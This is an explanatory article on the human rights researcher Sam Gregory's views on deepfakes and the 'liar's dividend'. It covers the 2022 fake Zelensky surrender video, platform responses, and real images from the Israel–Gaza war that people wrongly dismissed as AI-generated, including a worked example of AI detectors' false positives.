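# Sam Gregory on deepfakes in the Russia–Ukraine and Israel–Gaza wars

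## Who Sam Gregory is and what he argued before these wars

Sam Gregory is a human rights advocate and researcher who studies how people film abuses and why others believe or reject the footage. He spent 25 years at WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video and technology to defend human rights. From 2018, much of his work there was on deepfakes, which are images, video or audio made or altered with AI to seem real. They often show a real person saying or doing something they did not.

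In March 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a fake video showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender. From October 2023, during the Israel–Gaza war, people dismissed real images as AI-generated. Gregory commented on both, but he had already published most of his opinions, so readers can compare them with what happened.

### From cameras to deepfakes

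Gregory joined WITNESS in 2000 and led its programmes for more than fifteen years. The organisation announced his appointment as executive director on 4 April 2023 (humanrightsdefenders.blog, *Sam Gregory finally in the lead at Witness*, 2023). He stepped down on 28 August 2026, according to WITNESS's departure notice. His Tech Policy Press contributor page, *Sam Gregory*, lists him as a Visiting Scholar at American University and a board member of the Scott Trust, which owns The Guardian.

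WITNESS began by giving cameras to activists. Over time it also started building tools and lobbying the companies whose platforms carry the footage. *From Social Media to Deepfakes* (2024), Gregory's doctoral thesis, gives an example of both. With the Guardian Project, a collective of activist developers, WITNESS built ObscuraCam, a phone app that hides people's identities in photos and video. It then used the app as a working model when it persuaded YouTube to offer its own blurring tool.

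Filming an abuse and publishing the video are both dangerous. In the thesis, Gregory describes a problem that recurs in WITNESS's training work: a published video can expose the people in it to harm even when it does nothing for their cause because nobody notices it among everything else online. The same can happen when people see the video but don't believe it. An army accused of a killing can respond through spokesmen and broadcasters, while the person who filmed it may have only a phone. This is why Gregory, in *Authoritarian Regimes Could Exploit Cries of ‘Deepfake’* (2021), an opinion piece for WIRED, described the credibility of such footage as "one of the few sources of civilian power in authoritarian regimes".

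When Gregory argues for provenance standards or better access to forensic experts, he is partly arguing for things that he and his colleagues helped to build. He co-chaired the taskforce on threats and harms at the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which maintains an open technical standard for recording how a file was made and edited, which users see as Content Credentials. He has also sat on the International Criminal Court's Technology Advisory Board and on outside advisory groups to Twitter, Facebook and TikTok. In the thesis he acknowledges writing from a position of "privileged proximity and access".

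### What the terms mean

Gregory explained in a 2024 podcast for the Carnegie Council that the word "deepfake" caught on around 2017 and 2018 as a name for face swaps, most of them sexual images of women who had not consented. People made these with generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces fake images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. Training the two against each other improves the fakes. Gregory uses the word more broadly, to cover cloned voices and altered scenes too. A well-known early case is the 2018 video in which the actor and director Jordan Peele made a realistic Barack Obama speak Peele's own words. "Synthetic media" is the neutral term for all AI-generated or AI-altered material, whether or not anyone means to deceive with it.

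A shallowfake is real footage with a false date, place or caption, or with a crude edit such as slowed-down playback, and making one doesn't require AI. For example, someone might post a clip from 2010 as though it showed events in 2020. In DW Innovation's *In-Depth Interview*, from about 2020, Gregory said that a shallowfake can do exactly as much harm as a deepfake, and that the recipient of a WhatsApp message may not care which it is. He also said that journalists and fact-checkers asked most consistently for help in showing that a video was old or came from somewhere else.

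The "liar's dividend" is the advantage people gain when the existence of deepfakes lets them dismiss genuine evidence as fake. The law professors Chesney and Citron (2018) coined the term in *Deep Fakes*. Most of the harms they surveyed arise when a deepfake convinces people of something false, but they observed that "some of the most dangerous lies take the form of denials". They argued that once the public has heard that AI can forge recordings, someone recorded doing wrong can call the recording a forgery and be plausible enough to create doubt, even if nobody has made a deepfake. People other than the accused can also make such claims. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, some of Donald Trump's supporters dismissed his real concession speech as a deepfake.

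An AI detector is software that estimates whether a file was made or altered by AI. In 2021, amateurs in Myanmar ran a detained politician's videotaped confession through an online detector and got a score of over 90 per cent for fake, although Gregory thought the video was probably not a deepfake. One reason detectors can be wrong is that most learn from particular collections of fakes, so they may mainly pick up the flaws of the methods used to make those fakes. WITNESS (2018) had pointed out this weakness in the post that began its work on the subject.

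Provenance is information about how a file was made and edited, either attached to the file or recoverable from it. A photograph might carry a record of the camera that took it, the time, and any later cropping. Gregory began working on provenance well before the alarm about deepfakes, during the Syrian civil war, when WITNESS was trying to help people show that a video came from a particular time and place and that nobody had tampered with it. ProofMode, another app from WITNESS and the Guardian Project, grew out of that work. In the article *Deepfakes, disinformation and detection*, he welcomed a system in which people can choose to attach such a record, but worried about safety and the technical burden on journalists in different parts of the world.

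### "Prepare, Don't Panic"

On 11 June 2018, WITNESS and First Draft, a Harvard project on misinformation, brought together thirty technologists, researchers and journalists to discuss malicious uses of synthetic media. The campaign that followed was called "Prepare, Don't Panic".

Gregory aimed the second half of the slogan at headlines predicting that deepfakes would decide elections or disrupt society. He later said in the Carnegie Council podcast that he resisted these predictions because convincing political deepfakes did not seem technically feasible in 2018, and because people were already using the panic to discredit true accounts by journalists. "Prepare" meant building on the experience of reporters and human rights workers, who had spent years verifying footage and watching others call it fake.

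His claim about the technology depended on how difficult and expensive deepfakes were to make at the time. When very convincing Tom Cruise deepfakes appeared on TikTok in 2021, Gregory told VICE News that they had taken considerable effort and an impersonator. "We are simply not surrounded by deepfakes," he said, though he thought there were plenty of shallowfakes. He later recalled telling people as late as 2022 to stop worrying about deepfakes in elections. By early 2024 he thought there was reason for concern, chiefly because cloning a voice had become cheap and easy. He appears to have applied the same test to better tools rather than reversed his position, but his reassurances from 2018 to 2022 held only for a limited time.

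The liar's dividend poses a harder problem for the campaign. *Deep Fakes* argues that the dividend grows in proportion to success in teaching the public about the danger, so any campaign about deepfakes, even a calm one, gives more people the excuse that real footage is fake. WITNESS plainly saw this, since the first of the twelve recommendations in its *Prepare, Don't Panic* is to de-escalate the rhetoric, on the ground that "our words create many of the harms we fear". Gregory's answer was to concentrate forensic skills among those who verify footage for others, and to give everyone else a few simple habits: stopping, looking into the source, finding coverage they trust, and tracing the original context. He told DW Innovation that it was a bad idea to encourage people to think they could spot deepfakes by themselves.

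It isn't clear whether that is enough. In the WIRED piece, Gregory conceded that promoting tools and verification skills can feed a conspiratorial "disbelief by default", which is only a short step from constructive doubt. He did not say how a teacher could know in advance which of the two a lesson would produce.

### Who gets to check

Gregory also complained, in the European Science-Media Hub's *A scientist's opinion* (2019), that people were discussing solutions in Silicon Valley, Washington and Brussels, while the Global South had "borne the brunt of similar misinformation and disinformation". WITNESS therefore held expert meetings in Brazil, in South Africa in November 2019 and in Kuala Lumpur in March 2020. Johnson (2020) wrote up the South African meeting in *Report on a One-Day Expert Workshop on Understanding Deepfakes*, and WITNESS's *Deepfakes* (2020) covers the one in Kuala Lumpur.

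Gregory reported that participants in every region brought up the liar's dividend, which they thought was worst in places without strong established media. They said that most journalists had no forensic capacity. They feared attacks on reporters and civic leaders using fabricated sexual images or false accusations of corruption or drunkenness, and expected these to come from domestic actors, sometimes their own governments. The concern about governments affects who should have detection tools. Gregory pointed out that if only the BBC, Deutsche Welle, France 24 and The New York Times can use a good AI detector, most of the world has to do without one. A human rights group in Cambodia that regards its government as hostile cannot count on Facebook as an ally either.

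Giving everybody detection tools also helps forgers, who can keep adjusting a fake until it passes. In early 2021 WITNESS and the Partnership on AI, a body that brings companies and civil society together, discussed this dilemma with focus groups of 12 to 15 journalists, fact-checkers and activists from Brazil and sub-Saharan Africa. Many leaned towards controlled access through a trusted intermediary, but they also wanted open tools for people whom no intermediary would serve, and they warned against assuming that a country's dominant media houses are trusted there. After reviewing the discussions alongside the Myanmar case, WITNESS (2021) concluded that open tools without guidance were "more dangerous than useful". It called for a standing group of forensic experts to examine contested cases of high public interest, including cases where someone falsely calls real footage a deepfake. That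 proposal closely resembles WITNESS's later Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, in which forensic experts and companies examine suspected deepfakes for journalists and human rights workers.

### The warning about real footage

By February 2021, Gregory was giving at least as much weight to false claims of fakery as to fakes. His WIRED piece opens with a real video from Myanmar in which a woman leads an exercise class on a roundabout while a military convoy drives up behind her on its way to arrest members of parliament. For days, online sleuths borrowed the vocabulary of image forensics to debate whether she had used a green screen. Most of them were presumably just curious, but Gregory was concerned about what a government could do with the same suspicion. Myanmar's authorities had already circulated fake images and disputed real evidence of abuses, and calling such evidence a deepfake gave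 them, and others like them, a better excuse to dismiss it. He also expected governments to use the fear of deepfakes to justify "fake news" laws that silence critics.

His fullest treatment of all this is an article in the academic journal *Journalism*, published online in December 2021 and in the March 2022 issue. According to his summary in the thesis, he drew on the expert meetings to examine how deepfakes affect frontline witnesses, who film events, and distant witnesses, the analysts, reporters and investigators elsewhere who find, check and explain the footage. He considers the effects of deepfakes themselves, of talk about them, and of the proposed remedies. The talk helps perpetrators deny what they did, which harms civilian witnesses who already met with "radical doubt and distrust". The remedies can also do harm. If people come to need provenance records to be believed, those with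 good reason to stay anonymous may have to join a system they had no part in designing. Platforms, which handle far too much material to check by hand, will rely on automated judgements that are likely to go wrong on satire and remixes.

Consultations like these are good evidence of what experienced people fear and why, but not of how often a government successfully dismisses a recording as a deepfake, or how many viewers a real deepfake would fool. On both points, Gregory went into 2022 with informed expectations and a handful of cases.

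Those expectations concern two different failures. People may believe a fake, as they might have believed the surrender video, or they may disbelieve a real record, as many did with images from Israel and Gaza. General suspicion protects against the first failure but makes the second worse. The two are also corrected differently. A president who has been impersonated can appear on camera within minutes and deny the words. Whoever took or published a real photograph of a dead child has to prove that it is real, which is work that participants in the WITNESS meetings said they found exhausting.

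## The fake Zelensky surrender video and why it failed

On 2 March 2022, a week into the invasion, the Ukrainian government's Center for Strategic Communication warned that Russia might be preparing a deepfake of Zelensky announcing his surrender. This was pre-bunking, or warning the public about an expected falsehood before it appears. Ukraine's military intelligence agency also released a video that month about how states could use deepfakes to spread panic.

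The fake appeared two weeks later, on 16 March. Accounts differ slightly on where hackers put it. Thalen reported in the Daily Dot article *Hackers drop deepfake of Zelenskyy ordering troops to surrender* that the video was on the website of Segodnya, a Russian-language Ukrainian tabloid. The broadcaster Ukraine 24 said that hackers had put a still from the video on its website and a summary in the scrolling text of a live broadcast, according to Wired's *A Zelensky Deepfake Was Quickly Defeated. The Next One Might Not Be* (2022). The text urged Ukrainians to give up their weapons and falsely claimed that Zelensky had fled Kyiv.

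The video ran for about a minute. NPR's report, which Michigan Public carried as *Deepfake video of Zelenskyy could be 'tip of the iceberg'*, described the lip-sync as passable, but viewers soon noticed that the accent was off and that the head and voice did not seem authentic. The body barely moved. Malwarebytes' *Deepfake Zelenskyy video surfaces on compromised websites* (2022) noted that the eyelids snapped shut and open about three seconds in, and that the video looked like a press statement, while Zelensky's real wartime videos were informal. The forger could have fixed much of this, since The Decoder's *Possible Zelenskyy deepfake ridiculous yet historical* estimated that a much better version would have taken only a few hours of work.

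Minutes after Ukraine 24 posted about the hack, Zelensky published his own video, calling the fake a childish provocation and telling Russian soldiers to lay down their arms instead. Meta removed the deepfake from its platforms and alerted other companies, as Hetzner and Kahn (2022) reported in *Volodymyr Zelenskyy slams ‘childish’ viral deepfake*. YouTube removed it too. Twitter removed copies posted to deceive but allowed posts that exposed the fake. Meta and YouTube declined to tell Wired how they had found the video, while Twitter credited outside investigative reporting.

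The video spread further on Telegram and on VKontakte, a Russian social network that Kremlin allies control. Copies drew hundreds of thousands of views across the internet, according to the television station KHOU. Pro-Kremlin Telegram channels then began calling the video a fake too, but boasted that it had persuaded some Ukrainian troops to surrender. DFRLab's *AI tools usage for disinformation in the war in Ukraine* (2024) records the boast but cites no evidence for it.

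Nobody knew at the time who had made the video, and that does not seem to have changed. Twomey, Ching and colleagues (2023), in *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, wrote that Russia had not claimed responsibility and that no significant evidence of its involvement had emerged. DFRLab, a research lab at the Atlantic Council think tank, blamed "pro-Russian actors" in 2024 without naming a person, group or agency.

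### Gregory's explanation

Gregory, then WITNESS's programme director, spoke to the Daily Dot, NPR and Wired within about a day of the hack. He said the video failed because the government had "very specifically pre-bunked" this use of a deepfake, the video was "not very well done", and Zelensky could quickly debunk it in person. A fourth condition, that the audience trusted Zelensky, fits Gregory's argument, but he is not quoted as saying it. Wired's reporter, Tom Simonite, wrote that other targets' denials might not be so widely trusted.

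The conditions reinforced one another. People who had heard the warning had reason to suspect a fake when the video appeared, and the odd voice and stiff body seemed to confirm it. Zelensky, who knew for certain whether he had surrendered, then denied it himself, though this only helped if people believed him. His fame brought the warning international coverage, helped his reply spread, and may also have made the platforms act faster.

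Gregory put less weight on the forger's poor work than some other commentators did. He told Thalen that in countries without a warning and a quick denial, even poor deepfakes had made an impact, because they left room for debate about what was authentic. By contrast, Samuel Bendett, who studies Russian defence technology at the research organisation CNA, told Wired that a more professional video, released early in a more successful advance on Kyiv, could have caused a lot of confusion.

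The surrender video can't settle this because all the conditions were present at once. Twomey and colleagues' study of Twitter, discussed below, found 36 posts that treated news of the deepfake as expected and 109 that assessed deepfake technology, often remarking on its poor quality. This suggests that people posting in English, German or French noticed both factors, but it is weak evidence about Ukrainian soldiers, whom the forger needed to convince.

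Ukraine's preparation also went well beyond one warning. The 22 Ukrainian practitioners interviewed in 2023 for DFRLab's *How Ukraine fights Russian disinformation* described monitoring constantly, rebutting false stories at once and using old rebuttals as templates for new warnings, though they may have overrated their own work. In the first days of the invasion, Zelensky had used a video of himself and his team, known as "We are here", to rebut false reports that he had fled. So when the hackers claimed he had fled Kyiv, many Ukrainians had already seen him disprove it. This earlier rebuttal seems at least as important as the warning of 2 March.

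These defences failed against later deceptions in the same war. In one, hackers used doctored footage of former president Petro Poroshenko in a Zoom call with members of Ukraine's International Legion, and got them to agree with inflammatory comments about Zelensky. According to DFRLab, the flaws in the picture were blamed on a poor connection. In June 2022 the mayors of Berlin, Madrid and Vienna each held a video call with someone they took for Vitali Klitschko, the mayor of Kyiv, until strange questions made them suspicious. Twomey and colleagues think the pranksters probably reused clips from an old interview, or used lip-syncing, rather than generating a live deepfake.

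In both cases the person impersonated was a well-known Ukrainian, and the country was as well prepared as before. But on a private call, no wider audience can point out the faults, and the person impersonated doesn't know there is anything to deny. Gregory's conditions explain why a public fake failed, but they offer little protection against one aimed at a few people.

### The Myanmar video

Gregory contrasted the Zelensky video with the 2021 confession video from Myanmar that amateurs had run through an online AI detector. In it, a detained former minister said he had given cash and gold to Aung San Suu Kyi, the leader the military had overthrown. The military used the video to accuse her of corruption. Many journalists and citizens suspected it was fake because the man's face and voice were distorted.

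Hardly any of Ukraine's advantages applied. The authorities were circulating the footage, so they would not warn people about it. The former minister was in custody and could not speak freely, and others who knew the truth had far smaller audiences than Zelensky. Technical analysis did not establish whether the video was authentic, partly because its quality was so low. A year later, Wired still described the question as a mystery.

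The comparison is less neat than it looks, though. Gregory told Wired that elsewhere "even a poorly made deepfake can create uncertainty about authenticity", but he had earlier judged that this video was probably not a deepfake. If so, it isn't an example of a crude fake succeeding. It is closer to the reverse, a real recording that looked fake because it was crude. (A real recording of a prisoner's accusation is not proof of the accusation, since he may have spoken under pressure.)

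The Myanmar case does support Gregory's third condition. When the person on screen cannot speak freely, the public loses its best way to find out whether a video is real, and forensic tools may not be able to replace it. The case is much weaker evidence about pre-bunking, because nobody knows how people would have reacted to the same video after a credible warning.

### Whether the liar's dividend followed

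On the day of the hack, Gregory told NPR that he was also worried about the liar's dividend. He said it is easy to call a true video false and "place the onus on people to prove it's authentic". In the same report, Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, predicted that the next time Zelensky appeared on television, some viewers might wonder whether he was real.

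The best evidence on what happened next comes from Twomey and colleagues, most of them psychologists in Ireland, who carried out the first empirical study of deepfakes in wartime. They searched Twitter for posts from January to the start of August 2022 that contained the word "deepfake" together with "Zelensky", "Ukraine" or "Putin", and collected 4,869. They then removed:

- 1,984 posts that only passed on news articles
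- 691 in languages other than English, German and French
- 590 duplicates
- 212 that contained only links to images or videos
- 161 with too little text to interpret

One researcher read most of the remaining 1,231 posts and sorted them into themes that the whole team discussed. The counts roughly indicate how common each theme was in the sample.

The researchers found 60 posts that called real media fake and only 11 that correctly identified a deepfake. Another 85 expressed general distrust of footage from the war. Conspiracy theories about deepfaked world leaders appeared in 155 posts, and 21 called the whole war a deepfake. Many accusations concerned a real video of Putin in which a glitch made his hand seem to pass through a microphone. People used the glitch to argue that he was ill or in hiding.

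The search method produced part of this imbalance, so the result supports Gregory less strongly than it appears to. Twomey and colleagues acknowledge that their search would have missed people who believed the Zelensky video, since those people had no reason to write "deepfake". They also left out posts in Russian and Ukrainian, and could not always tell jokes from sincere claims or rule out that propagandists had written some of the posts.

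The study identified nobody who had escaped blame because of these doubts. It found only two incidents in which people mistook real war footage for deepfakes, although the team's ethical restrictions on combat footage kept them from estimating how common this was. Twomey and colleagues claim only to have seen the kind of environment in which a liar's dividend could develop. That is a fair reading of their data, and it makes Gregory's warning plausible but does not confirm it.

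Twomey and colleagues' findings raise more doubts about Gregory's first condition. They caution that pre-bunking may damage trust in real videos, and cite an experiment in which training helped people spot deepfakes but made them 9 per cent worse at recognising real media. They also looked at reactions to synthetic videos made by the Ukrainian government. In March 2022 it published a computer-generated video of bombs falling on Paris, and in April it released a deepfake of Putin walking around the ruined city of Mariupol and describing Russian war crimes. Fifteen posts about the government's synthetic videos expressed distrust of other Ukrainian material. One objection was that a government able to make such footage could have faked its evidence too.

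Gregory's phrase "very specifically" may point to a way of warning people about fakes without making them doubt every video. Ukraine told people not to believe a surrender announcement from Zelensky. Such a warning makes a real surrender announcement harder to believe, but gives people little reason to doubt a video of a bombed apartment block. A general warning that any video might be fake makes them doubt both. The Cork researchers did not compare the two kinds of warning, so this is a reasonable guess.

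### Whether fast removal became normal

In March 2022 three large platforms acted against the Zelensky deepfake on the day it appeared. A fake video from the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 did not get the same quick response. On 15 June a Facebook page posing as a news source posted 23 seconds of AI-generated footage of ruined buildings, captioned as live from Haifa, Israel. It drew more than 700,000 views. Six users filed nine reports, but Meta's automated systems never prioritised the video for human review. Software also sent it to outside fact-checkers, who had too much material to get to it.

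One of the users appealed to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. In *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025), Meta defended leaving the video up because it removes misinformation only where it is likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes. The two cases therefore differ in more than speed, since a false order to surrender might well meet that test, while a false picture of damage is less likely to.

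The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* explains why Meta didn't label the Haifa video instead. Meta can automatically put its ordinary "AI Info" label on still images by reading data that many AI tools embed in them. For video, it relies on the person posting to disclose the use of AI, which someone trying to deceive won't do. Meta also has a stronger "High Risk AI" label for material likely to mislead the public on an important matter, but only its in-house policy teams can apply it. They first looked at the video months later, after the Board had taken up the case, and decided it was too late for a label to be useful.

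WITNESS, which Gregory then led, argued in its *Submission to the Oversight Board* (December 2025) that platforms should explain how AI was used in a piece of content rather than treat all AI as deception, and should avoid removing too much. It took no position on whether Meta should have removed or labelled this video. One reason for these recommendations was that roughly a third of the genuine videos in recent cases of WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force had been publicly called AI-generated. The force sees only suspected fakes, so the share among all genuine videos is surely much lower.

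On 10 March 2026 the Board overturned Meta's decision to leave the video up without a "High Risk AI" label. It agreed that the rules did not require removal. Some members thought a label was not enough and wanted Meta to also limit the reach of such videos. The video was already gone by then, because the Board's questions had led Meta to investigate the page and disable three accounts behind it.

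The Board can overrule Meta on a single post, but its policy recommendations are not binding. It made seven, including a separate set of rules for AI-generated content and much more frequent use of the high-risk labels. In *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, Mansour gave the Board co-chair's account of Meta's 8 May reply. Meta declined to write the separate rules, said one recommendation was already part of its work and three were partly in place, and was still assessing the other two, including more frequent labelling. Mansour noted that some earlier recommendations had stayed under assessment for more than two years.

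On 3 March 2026 Nikita Bier, head of product at X (formerly Twitter), announced that users who post AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosing the use of AI would lose their share of advertising and other creator revenue for 90 days, and permanently if they did it again. They can still share the videos, as 404 Media's *X Will Stop Paying People for Sharing Unlabeled AI Generated War Footage* points out. X planned to find offenders through AI metadata and Community Notes, which are user-written corrections, according to New Kerala's *X Cracks Down on AI War Videos, Suspends Revenue for Undisclosed Content*. The rule could discourage people who post fake explosions for money, but it gives government propagandists and others who aren't paid by X no reason to stop.

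Fake calls for surrender have continued in Ukraine. In August 2026 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that pro-Kremlin Telegram channels had spread deepfakes of two Ukrainian lawmakers appearing to call for surrender and peace talks. gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026) gives their total views as about 130,000 in two weeks and describes Telegram as less moderated than the larger Western networks. View counts do not measure how many people believed the clips. But a lawmaker's denial is unlikely to reach as many people as Zelensky's did, and Telegram also helped spread the 2022 fake.

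Some newer fakes don't impersonate a specific person who can deny them. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is building fake Ukrainians* describes AI-generated "Ukrainian soldiers" who appeared on social media in May 2026. In one video, which drew 900,000 views, Ukrainians heard that their soldiers were dying so that politicians could buy villas. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026), the Financial Times reported in November that Russian military units were using AI videos to fake the capture of towns they did not control. To disprove one of those videos, Ukraine needs current evidence from the town, which takes longer to obtain than a statement the president records on his phone.

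## Real images from Israel and Gaza dismissed as AI-generated

When Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and the war in Gaza began, researchers who track disinformation feared a flood of AI fakes. Twelve days later Alex Mahadevan, who runs a media literacy project at the American journalism organisation Poynter, reported that AI had played only a small part in the false claims about the war. He wrote in Poynter (2023) that fact-checkers were mostly debunking shallowfakes, such as real footage from Syria, Turkey or earlier fighting in Gaza that people had posted as new.

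### What Gregory said

Mahadevan interviewed Gregory for the article, but the judgement that AI fakes were few is Mahadevan's own. Gregory suggested they were few partly because AI image generators restrict graphic and violent pictures. He predicted that misuse of AI around the 2024 US election would involve either fake audio or "claims of AI used to dismiss real content", which he said "we're seeing frequently".

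The restrictions can't have been very effective. WHYY's *Fake babies, real horror* (2023) described AI-made images of bloodied infants that had drawn millions of views by late November, though it agreed that most false claims about the war hadn't needed AI. Mike Caulfield, a researcher at the University of Washington, gave Poynter what seems a better explanation, which is that people film wars so much that anyone who wants to mislead can find real footage to misuse.

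Gregory returned to the subject on 8 November in *Advances in Deepfake Technology* (2023), his written testimony to a US House subcommittee. He wrote that WITNESS was seeing people dismiss real content from human rights defenders and journalists by claiming it was AI-generated. A number of the recent cases involved audio, where the technology had improved so much that the claim was "a plausible excuse, not a hypothetical". His footnote cites the case of an Indian politician who had called leaked recordings of himself deepfakes, but no case from Gaza.

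Gregory also didn't discuss Gaza when he spoke at the hearing. The senior Democrat, Gerald Connolly, displayed an AI-generated image of Gaza and said that such images had proliferated, but nobody asked Gregory about it, according to the full transcript (Miller, 2023, *Transcript*). In the Carnegie Council podcast, recorded about two months later, Gregory mentioned Gaza once, in a remark about making footage from conflicts harder to discredit. He also said that "maybe the majority" of cases reaching the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force involved people dismissing real footage as fake. His three examples were all recordings that senior politicians had disowned. The force's experts found that one was real and another was almost certainly real at least in part, but they couldn't determine whether the third was real.

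Gregory made a general claim and supported it mainly with examples involving politicians and audio. Other people documented the cases that can show whether it also holds for images of the Israel–Gaza war.

### The photograph of a charred body

In the first days of the war, Israel's official account and the office of Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu posted photographs on X that Netanyahu described as "horrifying photos of babies murdered and burned" by Hamas. One showed a small charred body. When the American commentator Ben Shapiro shared one of the images, many users accused him of spreading AI-generated content.

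The New York Times' *A.I. Muddies Israel-Hamas War in Unexpected Way* (2023) reported that someone then uploaded the picture to AI or Not, a free AI detector made by a six-person company in California, which labelled it "generated by AI". A post presenting a screenshot of this result as proof drew more than 21 million views before it came down. The company later said on X that the result should have been "inconclusive" because the image had been compressed and altered to obscure identifying details. It said it had since refined its detector.

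Hany Farid, the Berkeley forensics expert, examined the photograph and found no sign that AI had created it, according to 404 Media's *AI Images Detectors Are Being Used to Discredit the Real Horrors*. Logically Facts' *Generative AI and misinformation on the Israel-Hamas digital frontline* reports another check that found no doctoring, and a warning that detection software can produce false positives. The New York Times wrote that several specialists thought AI was "probably" not involved. Such examinations can't go much further, since a lack of visible traces doesn't prove where a picture came from.

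X's Community Notes added to the confusion, with some notes supporting the claim that the image was AI-generated and others refuting it. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, took a screenshot of these notes on 17 October.

Even if the photograph is genuine, Farid's examination could not establish whose body it showed, how old the person was, or who was responsible for the death. It also had no bearing on a separate claim circulating at the time, that Hamas had beheaded 40 babies. 404 Media noted that nobody had published evidence for the beheadings and that the White House had withdrawn its statement about them. Some people may have doubted the photograph because they had good reason to doubt the beheadings. That would have been a reason to ask for more information about the picture, but not evidence that it was AI-generated.

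The same problem arose with a video from May 2025 that showed Palestinians behind fences at an aid site in Rafah while a masked man made a heart sign at the camera. The site was run by the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, which Israel and the United States backed. Users on X called the video AI-generated. NBC News (2025) matched the light poles and fencing to satellite images and Israeli drone footage of the site, and Farid noted that details stayed consistent as the camera panned back and forth, which was difficult for AI video tools at the time. The video was real, but Alimardani and Rigot (2026), in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, argue that it was also propaganda, meant to suggest that Palestinians welcomed an operation that human rights organisations had condemned. (Mahsa Alimardani works at WITNESS, so she is not an independent source for Gregory's views.) The sceptics had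 grounds to distrust the foundation, but they expressed that distrust by wrongly claiming that the video was AI-generated.

### Palestinians accused of being fake

Early in the war, the director of a bombed hospital in Gaza gave a news conference, and some people online called the footage AI-generated. This accusation was relatively easy to answer because, as The New York Times pointed out, several sources had filmed the event from different positions. A forger would have had to produce several videos that matched in every gesture and object, and get them published through separate outlets.

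Most people in Gaza who film something are alone with one phone, so they have no second angle. Others may also sabotage their images by making them look AI-generated, a problem the hospital director didn't face. In April 2024 unknown people used AI to alter a photograph of an injured man at Al Shifa Hospital so that he seemed to have a third leg. According to Alimardani and Rigot, others then shared it as proof that images of Palestinian victims were AI-generated. The open-source investigator Tal Hagin found the original, but the altered version kept circulating.

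An ordinary deepfake fails once people notice that it is fake, but whoever spread the picture of the three-legged man as proof of Palestinian fakery needed people to notice. The picture did contain AI-generated content, so anyone who checked it would have confirmed the accusation unless they also found the earlier version. A viewer who concluded that one picture from the hospital was fake also had some reason to wonder about the rest.

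In May 2025 Saeed Ismail, a 22-year-old who had fled northern Gaza, posted a photograph of himself on the social network Bluesky while raising money to feed his family. A pseudonymous user with more than 20,000 followers noticed that the blanket in the picture had the words "pealistic" and "spfcation" woven into it. AI image generators were known for garbling text, and the user wrongly concluded, perhaps without malice, that Ismail didn't exist. Ismail posted more photographs and a video of the blanket, which his mother had bought at a local market before the war, but the accusations continued.

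Gizmodo's *The Rise of AI Is Making Life Even Harder for Real People* describes the evidence that Ismail was real. Its reporter saw his identity card and held a video call in which he walked around the room and showed the view from his window. GoFundMe, which hosted his appeal, had also verified the campaign. The accuser took the posts down because he couldn't prove the claim, but told Gizmodo, without giving his name, that he was still very sceptical.

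Gizmodo found a second case with almost the same cause. People suspected that a photograph of Sahar AlAjrami and two of her children in the rubble was AI-generated because her sandals read "HAPPY LUCKY rlorE DNUI". A shop in Libya had advertised the same sandals in June 2022, before AI image generators were widely available. Her ten-year-old son sat beside her with his leg in plaster, and she said an Israeli drone had shot him in the foot.

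Nonsense English is common on cheap goods in places where English is mainly decoration. People who had learned to treat such text as a sign of AI were therefore more likely to suspect a photo of a family in Gaza than one of a family in London, where text on blankets, if there is any, is spelled correctly. This is one of the better arguments for Gregory's long-standing advice against teaching the public to spot visual flaws.

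Such rules of thumb hurt critics of Hamas as well as supporters of the Palestinians. Logically Facts reported that users dismissed pictures of Hamas leaders living in luxury as AI-generated, citing the fingers and blurred faces. The pictures were real and dated from 2014.

### Why AI detectors mislead when fakes are rare

Ismail's accuser gave Gizmodo a good explanation of how he himself might have gone wrong. He said that people who spend their time where half the pictures are synthetic come to assume the same proportion everywhere. How far anyone should trust an AI detector also depends on the proportion of images that are synthetic.

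Suppose 1,000 images from a war are circulating and 20 of them are AI-made. A detector that catches 90 per cent of AI-made images and wrongly flags 5 per cent of real ones would catch 18 of the 20 fakes and flag 49 of the 980 real images.

| | Flagged as AI | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Real | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Of the 67 flagged images, 49 (73 per cent) are real. Yet the detector is right about 949 of the 1,000 images, so its makers could truthfully advertise it as about 95 per cent accurate. A detector that never flagged anything would be 98 per cent accurate. If half of the images were AI-made, the same detector would flag 475, and only 25 of those would be real. In the original example, most flags would be correct only if the detector wrongly flagged fewer than 18 of the 980 real images, an error rate below about 1.8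 per cent.

Real life differs from the example in ways that mostly make detector results less reliable. Images lose detail each time people compress and repost them, which contributed to the mistake about the charred-body photograph. People also choose which results to share, so someone who wants a real picture to be fake can try ten detectors and share only the answer they want. If each detector has a separate 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40 per cent. Different detectors probably make some of the same mistakes, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 5 per cent. However, people tend to test images that already look suspicious, and more of those may be AI-made.

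At the hearing where Gregory testified, David Doermann, a computer scientist who once ran a US military research programme on detecting manipulated media, put the accuracy of existing detectors at "80, 85% maybe". He said that even a detector that worked 99.9 per cent of the time would produce an almost prohibitive number of false alarms on the volume of material that large platforms handle.

### How much harm the dismissals did

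The cases prove that people dismissed real images, but not how often, or whether it changed many minds. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation based in London, tried to measure the accusations in *How The Specter of AI Has Distracted from The Reality* (2024). Its researchers read 1,200 posts about the Gaza conflict from late 2023 and late summer 2024, mainly from X, YouTube and Reddit. In the October 2023 sample, 62 per cent of the posts that mentioned a specific authentic image or video falsely called it AI-generated. About a quarter of all the posts said that most or all of the media from some group must be AI-generated.

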